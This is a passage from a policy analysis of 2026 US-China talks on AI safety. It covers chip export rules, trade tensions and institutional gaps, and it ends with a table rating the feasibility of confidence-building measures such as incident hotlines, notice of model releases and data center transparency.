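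The row on competition gives the view of He Weiwen, a Chinese trade expert quoted in Global Times's (2026) summit report, and the rest comes from the leaders and Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included the military understanding. When reporters asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil o*. The two accounts are compatible mainly because both give little detail.

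The chip rule also affects the dialogue. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and Bessent leads the AI talks with China. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* adds that China's Commerce Ministry objects to Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. So the department asking Beijing to be open about AI also punishes Chinese AI companies. This may give Bessent something to trade, but Chinese engineers will be wary of telling his staff anything.

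The talks are also part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes September's first round as part of the economic and trade consultations. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had set the next round for November 27 and were preparing it within the same framework. Neither government seems to have published a result by early December. Trade gives both sides a reason to keep meeting, but a tariff dispute could also interrupt warnings about escaped agents.

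Such a quarrel is quite possible. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. According to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*, in the days before December 1 Washington announced plans for new 20% tariffs on Chinese goods, a level Beijing had already accepted, and Beijing restricted exports of some advanced robots. On December 4, a Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain".

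The chip controls may also make Chinese programs harder to understand. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that the latest restrictions have slowed some Chinese models, that Alibaba is training its next one on its own chips and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. American analysts know what an Nvidia chip can do, and a Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia leaves records with a foreign operator. They will know less about work that moves to Chinese chips inside China. But the new rule makes foreign operators investigate their customers, so Washington may learn more about the companies that keep renting from them.

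Observers abroad can mistake domestic politics for strategy. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to VOA. If Doshi is right, an analyst in Beijing who saw the rule's timing as a calculated move before the summit would be mistaken, and there is no measure through which he could learn this.

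Beijing has not refused to talk, and Gulf News reports that it has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack. It evidently shares the American view that some models are dangerous to distribute. An article by Gilad Abiri (2026) in the financial magazine Caixin proposed that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before releasing a model. On November 10, Bessent had told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

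### Who would do the work

Asia Society thinks weak institutions may be a more immediate obstacle than mistrust. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the officials who know how to test frontier models are not the ones who can give orders. Without agencies that can set thresholds and follow up, an agreement between leaders yields "a channel rather than a process". It expects the work to take at least one to two years.

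Progress on the American side has been uneven. In June 2026 administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the new executive order took effect. Chinese officials thus lost one of the few public sources on what the American government thinks frontier models can do.

But the argument explains some delays better than others. An incident channel needs only a small institution. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people once leave is included. With a translator and an engineer also always on duty, each side needs about fifteen people, plus a few managers. Two governments that wanted the channel could find them in a month. Inspections and joint tests are harder to staff because they need hundreds of hours from people whom companies pay far more than governments do.

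### Which measures are feasible

In the table, "now" means both governments could act with their current staff and legal powers. "After preparation" means they would first need definitions, tools or reports from companies. Measures in the last group would require leaders to give up something they currently defend.

| Measure | Feasible | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the incident channel, with daily test messages | Now | The leaders have agreed to it, and it reveals almost nothing |
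| A glossary, message forms and an exercise with an imaginary accident | Now | Nobody has to disclose a real model or a real failure |
| More Track II meetings, and tests of released models | Now | Both already happen |
| Watching data centers by satellite | Now | Each side can do it alone |
| Joint reviews after incidents | After preparation | Companies must first report to their own governments |
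| Rules for hacking tests and escaped agents | After preparation | Washington needs a way to bind developers |
| Rules for autonomous boats and aircraft | After preparation | The militaries already meet, but need rules that software can follow |
| Notice before the release of a model with strong hacking abilities | After preparation | The rival will soon see the release anyway |
| A joint attempt to measure a harmless training run | After preparation | Engineers have to build and test the tools |
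| Notice of training runs, with their size | Political change | The figures would help enforce chip controls |
| Lists of data centers, with users and military tenants | Political change | Both governments would have to name what they most want to hide |
| Agreed flights over data centers | Political change | They add too little to satellite pictures to overcome Chinese objections |
| Exchanges that include military or state laboratories | Political change | Scientists would risk their careers, as they did after 1999 |
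| Visits to working data centers | Political change | Visitors could steal models or plan sabotage |

The exercise could be more useful than it sounds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios for how an AI error might start or worsen a war. Officials who worked through one together would quickly learn who answers the phone in the other capital and which terms the two sides use differently.

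Notice before a release is harder to judge. The other side would soon see a public release anyway, as it would a missile launch. A message one day ahead could say who will get access, whether the government asked for any restriction and whom to contact about security holes. In April, such a message would have answered some of the Chinese questions about Mythos, though not the one about the NSA. Companies would object to warning competitors, but a day is too short to copy a model. The arrangement would not cover a model that a government kept entirely for itself.

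Notice of training runs could move into the middle group if Washington promised not to use the figures to enforce export controls. Such a promise would be hard to believe, because officials could not forget the figures once they had seen them, and it would face strong opposition in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as closing dangerous loopholes. Reporting ranges instead of exact figures might be an easier compromise.

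A federal law requiring developers to report large training runs and serious incidents would do more than any of these bargains to make joint reviews and useful notices possible. Trump says he opposes any regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology. Some Democrats want far more than reporting. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

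A frightening accident could quickly make these measures more feasible, as the Cuban missile crisis did for the hotline. It could also make them less feasible if one government blamed the other for it.
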